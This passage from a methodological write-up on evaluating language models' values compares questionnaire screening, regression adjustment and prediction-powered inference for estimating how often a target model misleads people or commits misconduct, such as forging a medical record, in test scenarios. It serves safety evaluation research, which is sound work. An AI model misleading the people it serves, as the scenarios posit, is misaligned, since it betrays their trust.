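Sending each item in a separate request avoids the problem. If the items have to share a conversation, the researcher should shuffle them for each run and treat the whole run as one observation.

### Screening with a questionnaire

At Opus 5.5's prices, giving a 40-item questionnaire to 50 models costs little more than a dollar. One pass through Petri's seed instructions costs well over $100 for a single target model. Researchers could therefore save money by using questionnaires to ask every model about every value and running conversations only where the answers give cause for concern.

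A screening rule might select a scenario for conversation if the target model rates the misconduct as acceptable or if its rating is uncertain. Token probabilities can show this uncertainty, such as an even split between a 2 and a 7. Each item should be presented with its options in both orders, as in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025). High-stakes scenarios, such as forging a medical record, should be tested in conversation regardless of the rating.

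Screening with a questionnaire misses values that a model states well but acts on badly. For example, a screen based on Jung and colleagues' sexism questionnaire would have tended to miss the models that wrote the most stereotyped reference letters.

Even a questionnaire that points in the right direction can miss most of the problem. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 scenarios and the target would mislead someone in 200 of them. The questionnaire flags 200 scenarios, and the correlation between flags and behaviour is 0.3:

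| | Scenarios | Target would mislead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 88 | 44% |
| Not flagged | 800 | 112 | 14% |

A researcher who runs only the flagged scenarios misses 112 of the 200 cases. The rate in those conversations is 44%, compared with a true rate of 20% across all scenarios. Counting every unflagged scenario as harmless would lower the estimate to 8.8%.

A random share of the unflagged scenarios corrects this. Suppose the researcher also runs 50 of the 800, chosen by a random number generator, and the target misleads in 7. Each of the 50 stands for 16 scenarios, so the estimated overall rate is:

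(88 + 16 × 7) / 1,000 = 20%

The standard error is about 3.8 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from having only 50 unflagged conversations. Drawing all 250 conversations at random from the full 1,000 would reduce it to about 2.2 points. The best split for estimating the rate, about 66 flagged and 184 unflagged conversations, would reduce it only slightly further, to 2.1 points. However, random sampling would find only about 50 cases of misleading behaviour, compared with 95 from the screened design. Favouring flagged scenarios therefore helps a researcher collect examples to study, but not estimate a rate.

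The random share also tests the screening rule. If the target misled nobody in the 50 unflagged conversations, the upper limit on the rate of misleading in the other unflagged scenarios would be about 6%, by the rule of three. There could still be nearly 50 cases among the 800.

### Adjusting the average with regression

In the third design, called two-phase sampling, the researcher uses all the questionnaire answers to make the conversation average more precise. Each of N scenarios has a matching questionnaire item, and the researcher runs conversations for a random n of them. If those n happen to have worse questionnaire answers than the full set, their conversation scores are probably too high as well. The adjusted average is:

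estimate = ȳₙ + b(x̄_N − x̄ₙ)

Here x is a questionnaire answer, y is a conversation score, the bars mark averages, and b is the slope of a regression of y on x. Suppose 50 conversations have an average deception score of 3.4. The answers to their questionnaire items average 2.6, the answers to all 1,000 items average 2.4, and the slope is 0.9. The adjusted score is 3.4 + 0.9 × (2.4 − 2.6), or 3.22.

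To find the variance, write each conversation score as y = a + bx + e, where e is the part that the questionnaire can't predict. If y has variance σ² and its correlation with x is r, then bx has variance r²σ² and e has variance (1 − r²)σ². Putting this into the estimate gives:

estimate = a + bx̄_N + ēₙ

The average of x over the n conversations has dropped out. The predictable part is now an average over all N items, and only the unpredictable part is an average over n conversations:

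variance = r²σ²/N + (1 − r²)σ²/n = (σ²/n) × [1 − r²(1 − n/N)]

The factor σ²/n is the variance from the conversations alone, so the saving is r²(1 − n/N). With 50 conversations and 1,000 items, 1 − n/N is 0.95:

| Correlation r | Variance saved | 50 conversations are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 50.5 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 55 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 66 |
| 0.8 | 61% | 128 |

If questionnaire answers and conversation results have a correlation of 0.3, a thousand questionnaire answers reduce the standard error by only 4%, about as much as five extra conversations would. At a correlation of 0.8, they reduce it by 37%, as much as 78 extra conversations would.

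These figures hold only if the slope is known. In practice the researcher estimates it from the same conversations, which adds about 2% to the unpredictable part of the variance with 50 conversations and about 14% with ten. With ten conversations and a correlation of 0.3, adjusting would therefore make the estimate slightly less precise.

### When the questionnaire costs more than it saves

At $0.73 per conversation, the five extra conversations are worth about $3.40. A thousand one-digit answers from Opus 5.5 cost $0.62, so the adjustment is worth more than it costs. If the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the questionnaire costs $6.62, enough for nine conversations.

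To find the best that a questionnaire can do, let q be the cost of an item and c the cost of a conversation. Multiplying the variance by the total cost, as for scenarios and reruns, and choosing the best ratio of N to n gives the cost of a given precision relative to conversations alone:

relative cost = (√(1 − r²) + r√(q/c))²

At a correlation of 0.3, one-digit answers reduce the cost by at most 7%. Answers with reasoning reduce it by at most 3.5%, and only if the researcher uses roughly 165 items instead of 1,000 for 50 conversations. Combining the two methods saves money at this correlation only if a conversation costs at least 42 times as much as an item, compared with four times as much at a correlation of 0.8.

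Human time can cancel the saving. If a person paid $50 an hour spends one minute checking each item, checking 1,000 items costs $833, enough for more than 1,100 conversations. The adjustment is most useful when conversations are expensive. If a person reads every transcript, each conversation costs about $46, and the adjustment saves nearly $3,600 at a correlation of 0.8.

### Prediction-powered inference

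Machine-learning researchers use a closely related method called prediction-powered inference (PPI). Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the basic version, which combines a few expensive measurements with many cheap predictions of them. With M further items that have no conversation, it becomes:

estimate = average of (y − x) over the n conversations + average of x over the M other items

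The second average is the questionnaire estimate, and the first corrects its bias. If the questionnaire understates deception by 2 points on every item, the 2 points cancel and do not bias the combined estimate.

But the basic version gives questionnaire answers full weight, however weakly they correlate with the conversation scores. Suppose the questionnaire score x and the conversation score y have the same variance and a correlation of 0.3. The variance of y − x is then 2 × (1 − 0.3), or 1.4, times that of y. With 50 conversations and 950 other items that have only questionnaire answers, the variance of the estimate is 45% higher than it would be using the conversations alone.

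An improved version, PPI++, multiplies x by a weight λ, chosen to minimize the variance. If the questionnaire is uninformative, λ is near zero. In the example, the best λ is 0.95 times the regression slope b, which gives exactly the two-phase estimate.

The multi-source version, MultiPPI, handles several cheap measurements with different prices. It estimates how they correlate with the expensive measurement and with one another, then works out how many times to use each one, alone or in combination. Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested it in three experiments, each with 250 expensive labels:

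- They estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as cheap judges. Among the standard methods, Flash alone did best on small budgets and both models together did best on large ones. Pro alone was never the best choice, because its verdicts correlated with people's no better than Flash's did.
- They estimated the share of correct mathematical proofs with a judge that could think for 125, 250, 375 or 500 words. Short thinking was the better buy on small budgets and long thinking on large ones. Longer thinking didn't generally make the judge less biased, but it raised the correlation, which is what counts once the method has removed the bias.
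- They estimated how often biographies agreed with known facts, using debates between one to three copies of a small model. Again, the best standard method changed with the budget.

MultiPPI had a lower error than every standard method at every budget. With only ten labels, it still had the lowest error, but every method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value clearly less than 95% of the time.

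In these experiments, the cheap and expensive judges assessed the same material. A questionnaire item and a conversation are separate texts, so their scores are likely to correlate less than the judges' ratings did. The experiments are therefore better evidence on how to divide a budget than on how much a study of values would save by combining the two methods.

A single reply to a scenario's opening message, scored by a judge, may be a useful middle option for an interactive probe. Suppose each scored reply costs $0.02 and correlates with the full conversation at 0.6. Using about 4.5 single replies per conversation would then cut the cost by 19% under the relative cost formula, compared with 7% for one-digit answers that correlate at 0.3. MultiPPI could use both the single replies and the one-digit answers.

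### Measuring the right correlation

In all these formulas, r is the correlation, across scenarios within one model, between how acceptable the model rates each scenario and how much it misbehaves in it. Published correlations are usually not computed across scenarios within one model. Contreras's average of 0.09 is across models, and the correlation of less than 0.3 that Kovač and colleagues found between stated benevolence and coins given to a beggar is across simulated characters.

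Questionnaire ratings can correlate strongly with behavior across models without predicting behavior within any one model. Suppose cautious models rate all dishonesty as 1 and rarely mislead, while relaxed models rate it all as 3 and mislead often. The ratings separate the two groups well, but each model gives every item the same rating, so the ratings can't be used to predict which scenarios are more likely to make it mislead. For that, the items have to describe their scenarios in enough detail for a model's ratings to differ.

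Chance variation between reruns also limits r. A questionnaire answer can predict a scenario's long-run average but not how a particular conversation will deviate from it. With one conversation per scenario, r therefore can't exceed the square root of the intraclass correlation (ICC). At an ICC of 0.3, r can be at most 0.55, and it can reach 0.8 only if the ICC is at least 0.64.

To compare two targets on shared scenarios, the researcher redefines x as the difference between their questionnaire answers and y as the difference between their conversation scores. The correlation between these differences may be much lower than the correlation for either target alone, so the researcher has to measure it separately.

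Fifty conversations give only a rough estimate of r. If the observed correlation is 0.3, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.53, so the savings could be anywhere from almost nothing to 27%. One-digit answers are cheap enough to collect anyway. The researcher should commit to the adjustment before seeing the scores. Otherwise, a preference for one result could influence the choice between the adjusted and unadjusted averages.
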